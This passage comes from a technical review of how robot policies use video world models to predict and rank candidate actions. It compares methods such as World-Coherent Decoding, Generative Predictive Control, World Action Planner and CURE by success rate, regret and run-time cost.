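The middle row is almost the same as the control that picks the most typical candidate. That rule alone produced three of the seven extra successes. The simulator added four more, a gain of 10 percentage points with a 95% range of about −12 to +32. Even if that gain is real, it could come from selecting a better future or from querying the policy a second time. Giving the policy a randomly selected future would help distinguish these explanations.

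*EmbodiedSkills* lists several other methods that choose among a policy's proposed actions without predicting a future. One of them, KeyStone, looks for geometric agreement among the proposals.

The threshold can keep the simulator from running when planning would matter most. If a new glass stands in the way of the demonstrators' usual reach, the policy may still rate that reach as typical. The reach then passes the threshold, and the simulator never runs to predict the spill.

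The progress score has a related problem. It is the highest value reached at any point in the predicted chunk:

J = max over t of r̂(t)

If the hand grips the mug at a predicted progress of 0.8 and then knocks over the glass, J stays at 0.8 even if the score falls afterwards. The scorer can penalise the spill only by lowering the whole curve, including the part before the glass falls.

### Choosing the most reliable prediction

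*World-Coherent Decoding* (Zhang, Ito and colleagues, 2026) draws several pairs of video and action chunk from LingBot-VA without retraining it. It first ranks the pairs using two signals from the model's own denoising. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "test-time planning", but the method chooses by a standard other than the one that phrase suggests.

One signal is video surprisal, which is high when the model considers a video improbable. To estimate it, the computer follows the video through denoising and measures how quickly neighbouring samples spread apart or draw together:

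surprisal = −log p(ε) + Σ (rate of spreading × step size)

Here p(ε) is the probability density of the starting noise. If neighbouring samples end up twice as far apart along one dimension, the density halves and surprisal rises by log 2, or about 0.69. The other signal is action path effort, which measures how much the commands change during denoising. The computer rescales both signals across the candidates and takes their weighted average, and the robot executes the chunk with the lowest average.

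After each movement, the computer compares the predicted video with what the camera recorded. It uses the mismatch to train a small network that predicts how accurate future candidates will be. Once there are enough examples, this prediction replaces surprisal in the ranking.

None of these quantities measures whether an outcome is good. Suppose the model proposes a left-hand reach and correctly predicts that the glass will fall. The real video then matches the prediction, so the small network learns that predictions of this kind are reliable. Raising the penalty for spills would not change the ranking, because the ranking has no term for penalties. World-Coherent Decoding therefore compares candidates but does not meet the definition of consequence-sensitive planning.

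Removing flawed videos can improve even a policy that only acts on a predicted future, because a robot that converts such a video into commands will probably fail. Some of LingBot-VA's videos contained target objects that didn't exist or a gripper that drifted out of position. The failure rate was 4.9% in the quarter of runs where the video and what happened differed least early on, and 21.2% in the quarter where they differed most. Part of this link may exist because hard scenes cause both poor predictions and poor movements.

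The researchers ran the method on RoboTwin 2.0 with two versions of LingBot-VA. The fully trained version left little room for improvement, and success in randomised scenes rose only from 91.55% to 92.28%. For the other version, they reduced the amount of randomised training data. It produced these results in randomised scenes:

| How the robot chooses | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single sample | 55.8% |
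| Random candidate | 53.5% |
| Lowest action path effort | 55.1% |
| Lowest video surprisal | 55.4% |
| Lowest predicted mismatch | 59.3% |
| Complete method | 60.9% |

Zhang, Ito and colleagues usefully include random choice among the candidates, which few of these studies do. Random choice should perform as well as a single sample, so the 2.3-point gap between them gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Neither of the original signals did better than a single sample when used alone. Most of the gain came from the network that predicts mismatch.

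That network keeps learning from one episode to the next within a task, while the single-sample policy stays fixed, so some of the improvement comes from practice on the test tasks. Success rose by 16.4 points on the longest tasks, from 30.0% to 46.4%, but by only 3 to 4 points on the shorter ones. The paper averages over "multiple trials" without giving the number, so it's hard to judge how precise these figures are. Its real-robot evidence is a set of example runs in which the robot had to hammer an object under coloured light, with a blurred camera or among clutter.

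### Ranking and refining actions

Generative Predictive Control, or GPC, gives clearer evidence that predicted outcomes can improve actions, although it uses much smaller models. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling*, score the images that a separate world model predicts for each proposed action. One version of GPC ranks a fixed policy's proposals by this score. The other starts from one proposal and improves it:

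a ← a + η ∇ₐ S(f(o, a))

Here f predicts the outcome, S scores it, and ∇ₐ gives the direction in which a small change to the action raises the score fastest. The number η sets the size of each change. After 25 changes, the robot can execute a movement that the policy never proposed.

Refinement failed unless Qi and colleagues started the image model from the same noise each time. With fresh noise, two predictions can differ even when the action is the same, so the system can't separate the action's effect on the score from the noise's effect.

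They measured the results on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The score is the overlap between the block and the target, averaged over 100 starting conditions:

| Method | Proposals | Refinement steps | Score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1 | 0 | 0.642 | 0.5 |
| Ranking | 50 | 0 | 0.698 | 5.8 |
| Ranking | 100 | 0 | 0.739 | 11.7 |
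| Refinement | 1 | 25 | 0.791 | 39 |
| Both | 10 | 25 | 0.882 | 374 |

Refining a single proposal worked better than ranking a hundred, which suggests that the policy's proposals were limiting the result. But the policy was still necessary, since searches that started without its proposals, including the cross-entropy method, scored below 0.2.

Two further comparisons link the gain to prediction. When Qi and colleagues added random movements to the world model's training data, GPC's performance rose by about 10% with the same policy. They also compared GPC with V-GPS, which ranks actions by a learned value without predicting their outcomes. Across four simulated tasks, the better of two GPC ranking versions had the highest overall scores. V-GPS differs from GPC in how it rates actions as well as in omitting prediction, so this comparison tests the effect of prediction less directly than the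 one in Cosmos Policy.

In an easier version of the task, GPC received the exact position of the block instead of images. The policy alone scored 0.812, and ranking 1,000 proposals raised this to 0.932. Ranking 5,000 gave 0.934, and planning with the real simulator as a perfect predictor gave 0.952, so neither more candidates nor better predictions could have helped much. On real robots, GPC also did better than the policy alone at pushing the block and folding clothes, but with only ten trials.

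### Revising a plan after predicting its outcome

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) gets its main proposals from a vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rather than from an imitation policy. The proposals are steps such as moving to a point or closing the gripper, and a controller converts each step into commands. A video model with 1.3 billion parameters then predicts the outcome, using drawings of the arm's future poses as its action input.

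The vision-language model examines this predicted video and can correct the plan. In one test with a real robot, the prediction showed a can hitting the rim of a basket, so the system raised the gripper before moving. The system then tries several positions near the corrected one in the video model, and the vision-language model picks the best result. If the system has an imitation policy for a skill such as grasping, the video model also predicts how that policy would continue from each position.

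The tests covered sequences of two tasks that the training data contained only separately, familiar tasks with the objects moved, and new tasks without demonstrations. For comparison, the researchers ran the same system without predicted videos, so that it executed its first plan directly. They also used the same video model and the same kind of scoring to rank actions proposed by a VLA:

| Test | Trials per method | VLA π0.5 | Ranked VLA proposals | Planner without predictions | Full planner |
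|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks in sequence | 250 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Moved objects | 300 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks | 100 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks, real robot | 40 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

The gap between the last two columns is the largest effect of predicted outcomes in any of these studies. On the real robot, the difference is 55 points, with a 95% range of about 37 to 72 even with only 40 trials per method. The version without predictions also included additional reasoning by the vision-language model, so that reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap.

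The predicted frames might explain part of the gap simply by showing the arm's future position from several cameras, which could reveal that the planner had misjudged where an object was. Correcting that mistake requires predicting where the gripper will be, but not how the object will move. Zhang, Huang and Du could test this by giving the vision-language model the drawings of the arm over the current image, without predicted movement of the objects.

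The ranked VLA proposals did little better than the VLA alone, despite using the same video model. When the objects had moved, the VLA often reached for their old positions, and choosing among those reaches couldn't help. *EmbodiedSkills* also reports small gains from choosing among one policy's proposals, using five candidates and three separately trained predictors. Success rose from 76.3% to 78.6% on MetaWorld, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks, and from 77.1% to 77.9% on five-task chains in CALVIN, another benchmark.

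World Action Planner did well partly because the candidate actions it evaluated were sensible. With only one predicted trajectory and a correction, it succeeded in 58% of the two-task trials, 66% of those with moved objects and 65% of those with new tasks. VLMPC, an older search method, used 16 samples and received perfect predictions from the simulator. It did worse on the first two sets of trials, at 46% and 50%, but better on new tasks, at 76%. The complete World Action Planner used six samples.

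This is good evidence that a robot can use a video model to reject a bad plan. But the vision-language model makes the plan and judges the predicted result, while the video model only makes the prediction. This evidence doesn't show that a WAM does the same when it produces video and action together.

### What comparison costs at run time

Cosmos Policy takes 0.95 seconds on one H100 GPU to produce a two-second action chunk. With planning, it takes 4.9 seconds on eight H100s, or about 41 times as much GPU time. For each candidate, the network performs 10 denoising steps for the action, 15 for the three predicted states and 75 for the 15 values, so most of the steps go into estimating the value of the predictions.

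The robot stands still during this computation. An attempt at the candy task can last 44 seconds, or 22 chunks, so the pauses would add up to 108 seconds with planning and 21 without it. The robot also acts on an older image. By the end of a chunk, the image is nearly seven seconds old, compared with about three without planning. Kim and colleagues therefore list moving scenes as a limitation.

GPC ranks ten proposals on a real robot in about three seconds. τ0-WM's policy takes about 0.22 seconds per decision when it doesn't compare candidates, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how long the simulator step takes or how often it ran. In World-Coherent Decoding, most of the computation after the initial phase goes into generating the extra videos, since the small network adds almost nothing.

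Using fewer denoising steps is one way to save time. Without planning, cutting the steps from five to one reduces Cosmos Policy's time on RoboCasa from 0.61 to 0.16 seconds, and success falls only from 67.1% to 66.4%. Kim and colleagues didn't test planning with one step, which would require not only good actions but also predictions accurate enough to show which of two actions is better.

Another way is to plan less often. The master's thesis *Imagining Before Acting* (Pan, 2026) describes ForesightIL, which takes candidate actions from a fixed imitation policy and predicts their outcomes as abstract features. Its scorer estimates how many steps remain before the goal, so a scene that looks like the goal doesn't automatically score well. Another component uses the world model's internal activations to estimate the model's error, and the system runs the full planning procedure only when that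 estimate is high.

One possible reason to plan most thoroughly where the predictor is least reliable is that a large expected error marks an unfamiliar situation, in which the imitation policy's usual action is also more likely to be wrong. If so, this rule might detect a new glass that τ0-WM's test of typical actions would miss, provided the glass produces unfamiliar activations in the model.

Pan reports that ForesightIL performed as well as a version that always planned, with about half as much planning and up to half the computation. It also did substantially better than the imitation policy alone on four simulated benchmarks and two real-robot tasks. These comparisons show that much of the planning was unnecessary, but they don't separate the benefit of the predictions from other benefits of choosing among several actions.

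If Cosmos Policy could likewise skip planning for half of its chunks without losing accuracy, its average pause would fall from 4.9 seconds to about 2.9, which is still longer than the two seconds of movement that follow.

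## Whether video models predict well enough to rank actions

A system that compares candidate actions depends on its predictor, but some prediction errors don't affect its choice. Suppose a reach to the left of the glass succeeds 50% of the time and a reach to the right 60%. A model that predicts 20% for the left and 30% for the right is wrong by 30 points on both, but a planner that uses it still chooses the better reach. With a model that predicts 56% and 54%, the planner chooses the worse one, even though each prediction is wrong by only 6 points.

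The first model leads to the better decision because its errors are the same for both actions. A planner will rank two actions correctly if the model's errors on them differ by less than the actions' true values do. A convincing video doesn't guarantee this, because most of the picture (the table, the walls, the arm) looks much the same whether or not the glass falls. A model can reproduce nearly all of it and still mispredict what happens to the glass.

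*PiL-World* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a video model's predicted success rates were far too low but in the right order. The same policy ran on a real two-armed robot and inside video models, which predicted the camera images after each action chunk and fed them back to the policy. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 97% of attempts at stacking bowls, 83% at sorting cubes and 50% at stacking blocks. In an existing model called Ctrl-World, it succeeded in 24%, 12% and 5%, which is too low by 63 points on average. The paper's own model, which has 14 billion parameters and learned from failures as well as successes, was off by only 12 points. That makes it much more useful for judging whether a robot is ready for work, though it ranked the tasks no better. Ranking two similar movements in one scene is much harder than ranking three tasks of very different difficulty.

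### How a search finds the model's mistakes

When prediction errors differ between actions, a larger search is more likely to choose a worse action. Suppose the model accurately predicts a familiar movement's true score of 8. Unfamiliar movements have a true score of 5, and the model's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. A single unfamiliar candidate has a 7% chance of getting a predicted score above 8. With ten such candidates, the chance that at least one does is 50%, and with fifty it is 97%. When this happens, the planner executes a movement worth 5 instead of one worth 8, even though the model is just as accurate as it was in the smaller search.

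*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) measured this effect with a small model that controls a simulated robot pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. The model predicts the positions of the block and the robot rather than video. Its planner scores 256 twelve-step plans, executes the first action of the best one and searches again. Coverage is the largest share of the target that the block covers during an episode. With 164 demonstrations as the only training data, the planner reached an average coverage of 43.8%, much worse than the 72.1% that the same network's policy reached without search.

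Pandya then trained the model on the results of actions that the demonstrators didn't take. From every fourth recorded state, the simulator ran a randomly altered version of the next eight actions. This produced about 48,000 steps of data, most of them used for training. The rank correlation between predicted and true costs rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and the average regret of the chosen plans fell from 7.56 to 2.77, in units close to pixels. With this model, the planner reached 78.4% coverage, about the same as a network trained only to imitate the demonstrators (78.3%), but the planner completed the task more often (32.8% of episodes against 23.3%).

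Even the improved model overestimated the progress its selected plans would make, predicting an average of 10.9 pixels when the plans achieved 1.2. When Pandya used the simulator to score the plans but kept the learned proposals, coverage rose by 12.2 points. Giving the proposer exact simulated states while still scoring with the model produced no detectable gain. In this system, the predictions used for scoring were a bigger problem than the proposals.

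### Model error and data support

How much harm an error can do also depends on how often the training data contain the actions in question. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, derive a limit on regret from these two quantities. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who built Cosmos Policy.)

Write μ(x, a) for the true average value of action a in scene x, û(x, a) for the value the model predicts, and a* for the best action. Each true value is the prediction plus an error. The regret of a planner π therefore has two parts: the difference between the model's errors on the best action and on the planner's choice, and the difference between their predicted values. Kim and colleagues bound the first part and arrive at

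Reg(π) ≤ ε · ‖α_π* − α_π‖ + E[ û(x, a*) − û_π(x) ]

Here ε is the typical size of the model's error on the training data, after subtracting the average error over all actions in each scene. An error that is the same for every action, like the 30 points in the first example, therefore does not affect ε.

The ratio α_π is π(a | x) / π_b(a | x), where π_b is the policy that produced the recordings. It is large when the planner relies on an action that the recordings rarely contain, and α_π* is the same ratio for a perfect planner. Data support is how well the data cover the relevant actions.

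The last term is the predicted value that the planner gives up by not taking a*. It is never positive for a planner that always picks the highest prediction. Kim and colleagues' main planner gives up some predicted value on purpose, because it favours actions that are common in the data:

π(a | x) ∝ π_b(a | x) · exp( û(x, a) / β )

Preferring actions close to the recorded policy's is a form of regularization, and β sets its strength. A large β makes the planner copy the recorded policy, while a β near zero makes it choose actions using only the model's predictions.

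A case with two actions shows how much support matters. Suppose the better action makes up a share p of the recordings, and a planner that always picks the highest prediction takes the other one. The norm in the first term is then √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)). With ε = 0.05, the limit on regret is as follows:

| Share of the better action in the data | Norm | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
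| 5% | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.5% | 14.2 | 0.71 |

So a model with a given measured error may be safe to plan with in one case but not in another. The bound describes the worst case, and actual regret can be much lower. It also assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and its outcome, so it doesn't cover cases like the expert who knows which box holds the prize.

Developers can't compute the bound directly, because they don't know the best action. Kim and colleagues' method, CURE, instead compares the planner with each fixed action b:

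Cert_b = E[ û_π(x) − û(x, b) ] − ε ‖α_b − α_π‖

CURE subtracts an allowance for model error and poor support from the planner's predicted advantage over b. If the result is above a small negative tolerance for every b, CURE certifies the model for planning. Otherwise, it collects new recordings of poorly supported actions. It can also give rare actions more weight in training, or generate more predictions per action before choosing.

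### Convincing videos and poor choices

Kim and colleagues tested the method in simulated and real settings:

- a simulated ball that has to be kicked towards a goal line in gusty wind
- a simulated arm that either pushes a block or reaches for a point
- Language-Table, a task in which a robot pushes blocks around a table, in simulation and on real video

A real recording shows outcomes only for the actions that were executed, so a separate model estimated the outcomes of the others. In every setting, the planner chooses one action from a fixed set. Regret is scaled so that the best action in the set scores 0 and a randomly chosen one scores 1 on average.

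The main world model is a video generator with 28 million parameters, small enough for the researchers to repeat each result with 20 random seeds. CURE's advantage also held with models of 115 million and 340 million parameters, a diffusion world model called DIAMOND, and CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained generator with 2 billion parameters.

In the Language-Table simulation, the quality of a video was almost unrelated to the quality of the decision based on it. Among any one model's decisions, the correlation between regret and PSNR, a measure of how closely predicted frames match the real ones, was about −0.03. The 22% of decisions that the certificate approved had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The 22% with the best PSNR had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. One possible reason is that a push that barely moves the block is easy to render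 but rarely the right choice.

Comparing whole models gave a similar result. The standard model's videos were more realistic than CURE's, with a Fréchet Video Distance of 22 against 80 (lower is better), but its regret was 3.1 times CURE's. In one example with the arm, the standard model produced a sharp video of the tip reaching its goal, but the real arm missed. CURE's video showed a blurred arm but led to the best available action.

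*World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests larger generators by whether they help an agent finish a task. The agent chooses among several plans by best-of-N, using a video model as the predictor. In a task where the agent moves around a building to identify a partly hidden object, success correlated more clearly with controllability (how closely the predicted view matches the real view after the same movement) than with visual quality. Further training on recordings with actions raised the success rate with Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter generator, from 58.3% to 62.6%. The highest rate, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had no such training, so a strong general video model can be useful for predicting how a view changes.

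The same generators helped much less with moving objects. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, with 50 episodes each, an agent based on a vision-language model succeeded in 44.5% of episodes without a video model. Adding any one of five generators without further training gave 44.0% or 44.5%, and the best further-trained generator gave 46.5%. With 200 episodes per condition, a gain of two points could easily be chance. A weaker diffusion policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7% with the same further-trained generator. That gain is too large for chance, but there was no control that picked among the proposals at random, so we can't tell how much of it came from the predicted videos.

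Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the difficulty of predicting contact and the robot's motion. In the mug example, a model could predict the view from across the kitchen very well and still fail to predict whether the gripper's sleeve will catch the glass.

### When more candidates help

Adding candidates helped Kim and colleagues' planners only when the data covered the relevant actions. The researchers recorded a policy that usually takes one default action, then tested the planners in scenes that need a different one. To vary the coverage, they made other actions 25%, 5% or 0.5% of the recordings.

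A retargeted model gets extra training on rare actions and on the actions the planner tends to choose. At partial support, raising the number of candidates from 16 to 128 cut this model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. The standard model's regret fell less, from 0.45 to 0.30. At low support, more candidates didn't help. The standard model's regret was 0.75 with 16 candidates and 0.77 with 128.

Generating several videos per action and averaging their scores had the same limit. Going from one video to 16 lowered the retargeted model's regret from 0.17 to 0.12 at partial support, but left it above 0.68 at low support. Averaging reduces random variation between videos, but it doesn't correct a model that consistently predicts the wrong outcome for an action that is rare in its training data.

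At low support in the Language-Table simulation, adding 300 recordings of poorly covered actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 from the original policy, or 300 chosen where the model was most uncertain, reduced it only to 0.38. A model's uncertainty can be low even for actions missing from its training data, so it is an unreliable guide to which recordings to add.

This supports training on failed attempts as well as successes, as Cosmos Policy does before using its model to plan, rather than training only on successes.

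### The comparison with a WAM rule

Kim and colleagues also compared decision rules. All the methods that needed a world model used the same standard one, so the differences come mainly from the decision rule. The table gives regret averaged over four of the settings, excluding the one in which an arm reaches for a point.

| How the system chooses | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
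| Copy the recorded policy | 0.991 | 0.959 | 0.985 |
| WAM rule | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.458 |
| Compare actions with the standard world model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

Comparing actions did much better than the WAM rule, especially at partial support, where regret was about a third of the WAM rule's. The gap at low support is probably larger than it looks, because the WAM rule also had the 300 recordings that CURE collected. The standard model's regret with 300 new recordings was 0.436.

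The WAM's high regret in the table is only limited evidence that acting on a predicted future is worse than comparing several. The WAM tested there is a decision rule applied to a small video model, not a system like DreamZero. The main paper describes this baseline only as "the rules that world-action models use", citing UniPi and pico-WAM. UniPi acts on a single video, while pico-WAM's planner compares candidates, so a single figure for both doesn't show which part of the rule caused the high regret.

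The test's design also favours comparing actions. The recorded policy almost always takes its default action, which is about as bad as a random one in the test scenes, so any rule that stays close to the recordings will do poorly. In most robot datasets, by contrast, the demonstrators are good at the task and their usual movement is the right one. The study is more like asking a robot to reach around a glass when no recording shows that movement.

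Size and pretraining could matter too. DreamZero has 500 times as many parameters as the main model in this study and started from a generator trained on a huge range of video, so it might produce a sensible detour that the small model can't. It also takes a new image before every chunk, while Kim and colleagues' planner makes one choice for the whole video. Their checks on larger models support CURE's advantage and the value of the certificate, but they don't show that the WAM rule would do as badly in a large robot policy.

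### Whether the video follows the command

A model can rank actions only if its predictions change correctly when the action changes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested this with 1,750 action sequences on the 50 tasks of the RoboTwin simulator. The simulator executed each sequence to show the true result, and the video model predicted the result from the same starting images. A separate network then read the gripper's path from the predicted video. On videos from the simulator, this network was accurate to about 3 millimetres.

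The action sequences came from five sources: expert demonstrations, expert movements transferred to a different starting state, slightly altered expert movements, the choices of a learned policy, and samples from the full range of feasible movements. All six models had trained only on expert demonstrations, and all did worse on the other sequences. Their error, which combines position and rotation and includes a penalty for unusable images, rose by the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres. Without the penalty, it rose by 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres, which is enough for a gripper to miss a handle or hit a glass.

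Again, the model with better image quality did not necessarily follow commands more accurately. LingBot-VA, one of the six, passed the image-quality checks in 95.6% of cases, compared with 87.1% for NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5. But without the penalty, LingBot-VA's average error was 4.7 centimetres and Cosmos-Predict2.5's was 1.9. LingBot-VA already predicts the effects of commands during normal use, so its result is some evidence of how well it would work if developers used those predictions to compare actions. It would need more varied training first.

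Training on a wider range of actions reduced the error, in one model from 7.1 to 3.7 centimetres. Chen and colleagues also trained their own model directly on differences. They took pairs of recordings with the same starting image and different actions, A and B, and gave the network the same noise ε for both. For clean clips y_A and y_B, the difference between the two correct outputs is

(ε − y_A) − (ε − y_B) = y_B − y_A

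The noise and everything the two clips share cancel out, leaving only the differences caused by the change of action. The full method, which also used more varied data and an additional training signal, had the lowest error of all the models tested.

This test tracks only the gripper, not the objects around it. It would miss the error if a model placed the arm correctly in every frame but showed it passing through a glass without knocking it over.

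*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) introduces a training method, AFFECT, that looks at the whole image. A robot plays with objects under the control of a learned policy, while a computer adds random noise to its commands and records that noise. If stronger pushes move a cube farther in the real recordings, the generated videos must show the same relationship. The method measures this with

Σ ( E[ g · (φ(O) − φ(Ô)) ] / s )²

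where g is a feature of the added noise minus its expected value, φ is a simple measurement of the video, O is the recorded video, Ô is the generated one, and s puts the terms on a common scale. The sum runs over all pairs of noise features and video measurements. It is zero when every measurement responds to the noise, on average, as it does in reality. Because the noise is random, hidden facts about the scene can't influence it. The method also doesn't require anyone to reset the scene and try a second action.

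The researchers checked whether policies that did well in the generated videos also did well on a real robot. On a Franka arm with the DROID setup, the correlation between the two success rates rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when they added AFFECT to a world model called DreamDojo. They then used each model, with the same learned scorer, to choose among actions proposed by five versions of a policy. On five simulated tasks, random choice succeeded in 46.7% of trials, DreamDojo in 60.0%, and DreamDojo with AFFECT in 68.3%.

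This experiment is useful evidence that better predictions of an action's effects lead to better choices, because it includes a random-choice control and the two models it compares differ only in their predictor. But the three percentages are consistent with 60 trials per method. With that many trials, the gain from AFFECT would have a 95% range of about −9 to +25 points, and the result would need repeating.

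### Good ordering, bad choice

A model that orders most pairs of actions correctly can still choose badly, because the robot executes only the top-ranked action. For example, 18 candidate actions form 153 pairs. If a model ranks the worst action first and the other 17 in perfect order, it gets 136 pairs (89%) right, but the robot executes the worst action.

Sun found a milder version of this in the simulated peeling task. For each of 72 scenes, the simulator computed the results of 18 blade strokes with different depths and angles. A small predictor, which works with surface points and not video, then ranked the same strokes. Sun trained it with three ways of describing the blade's position:

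| Position relative to | Pairs in the right order | Best stroke ranked first | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room | 48.4% | 5.0% | 0.653 |
| The fruit | 68.1% | 0.6% | 0.681 |
| The patch of surface being cut | 72.9% | 37.8% | 0.226 |

Regret is 0 for the best stroke and 1 for the worst. Switching the reference from the room to the fruit put many more pairs of strokes in the right order, but regret rose slightly. The second predictor could generally tell good strokes from bad ones but almost never found the best one, which a random guess would find 5.6% of the time. The difference in regret between the first two rows is small, and the figures are averages over only five training runs, so it is safer to conclude that much better ordering didn't improve the choices than that it made them worse. Reporting only the correlation between predicted and true scores could therefore overstate how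 useful a model is for planning.

### Comparing actions in the same situation

Some of the noise in a comparison comes from circumstances unrelated to the action. Suppose a video model predicts the left-hand reach with a heavy, stable glass and the right-hand reach with a light one that tips easily. The left-hand route may get the better score only because its imagined glass was heavier. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a world model that draws one set of hidden circumstances, such as masses, friction and random disturbances, then predicts the outcome of every candidate action under that same set.

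If the scores of two actions each have a standard deviation of σ, and the planner averages M predictions for each, the variance of the estimated difference is

2σ² / M with separate circumstances, and 2σ² (1 − ρ) / M with shared ones.

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores across circumstances. If ρ = 0.8, the factor 1 − ρ is 0.2, so the planner needs only a fifth as many predictions for the same precision, for example 20 shared pairs instead of 100 separate ones.

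For example, when σ = 0.2 and M = 8, the standard error of the difference is 0.10 with separate circumstances and 0.045 with shared ones. If one action is really better by 0.1, sharing circumstances lowers the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order from about 16% to 1%.

Errors in the model can cancel in the same way. Yang and colleagues write the predicted return as the true return plus e₀(ξ) + e₁(ξ, a), where ξ stands for the hidden circumstances and a for the action. The first error is the same for every action, so it disappears when the planner subtracts one score from another. This would happen if the model made all surfaces too slippery and that lowered every route's score by the same amount. The second error depends on the action, so it remains after the subtraction. For example, the model might wrongly predict that a left-hand reach near a glass is safe because its training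 data included no such reaches. Scoring all the actions under the same circumstances would then reduce the noise in the comparison but would not correct the error.

The benefit is also largest for similar movements. Two right-hand reaches that differ by a centimetre will mostly succeed or fail together, so their correlation ρ is close to 1. A left-hand reach and a right-hand reach depend on different obstacles, so ρ may be much lower.

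Using the same starting noise for every candidate is a simple way to approximate this in a video generator. Qi and colleagues found that their method failed to refine actions without it. But the same noise doesn't necessarily produce a glass of the same weight in both videos, because ordinary training doesn't tie any particular part of the noise to a physical property. WhatIf is meant to represent such properties explicitly. Yang and colleagues propose experiments with cloned simulator states to test whether this improves the ranking of actions, but they report no results yet.
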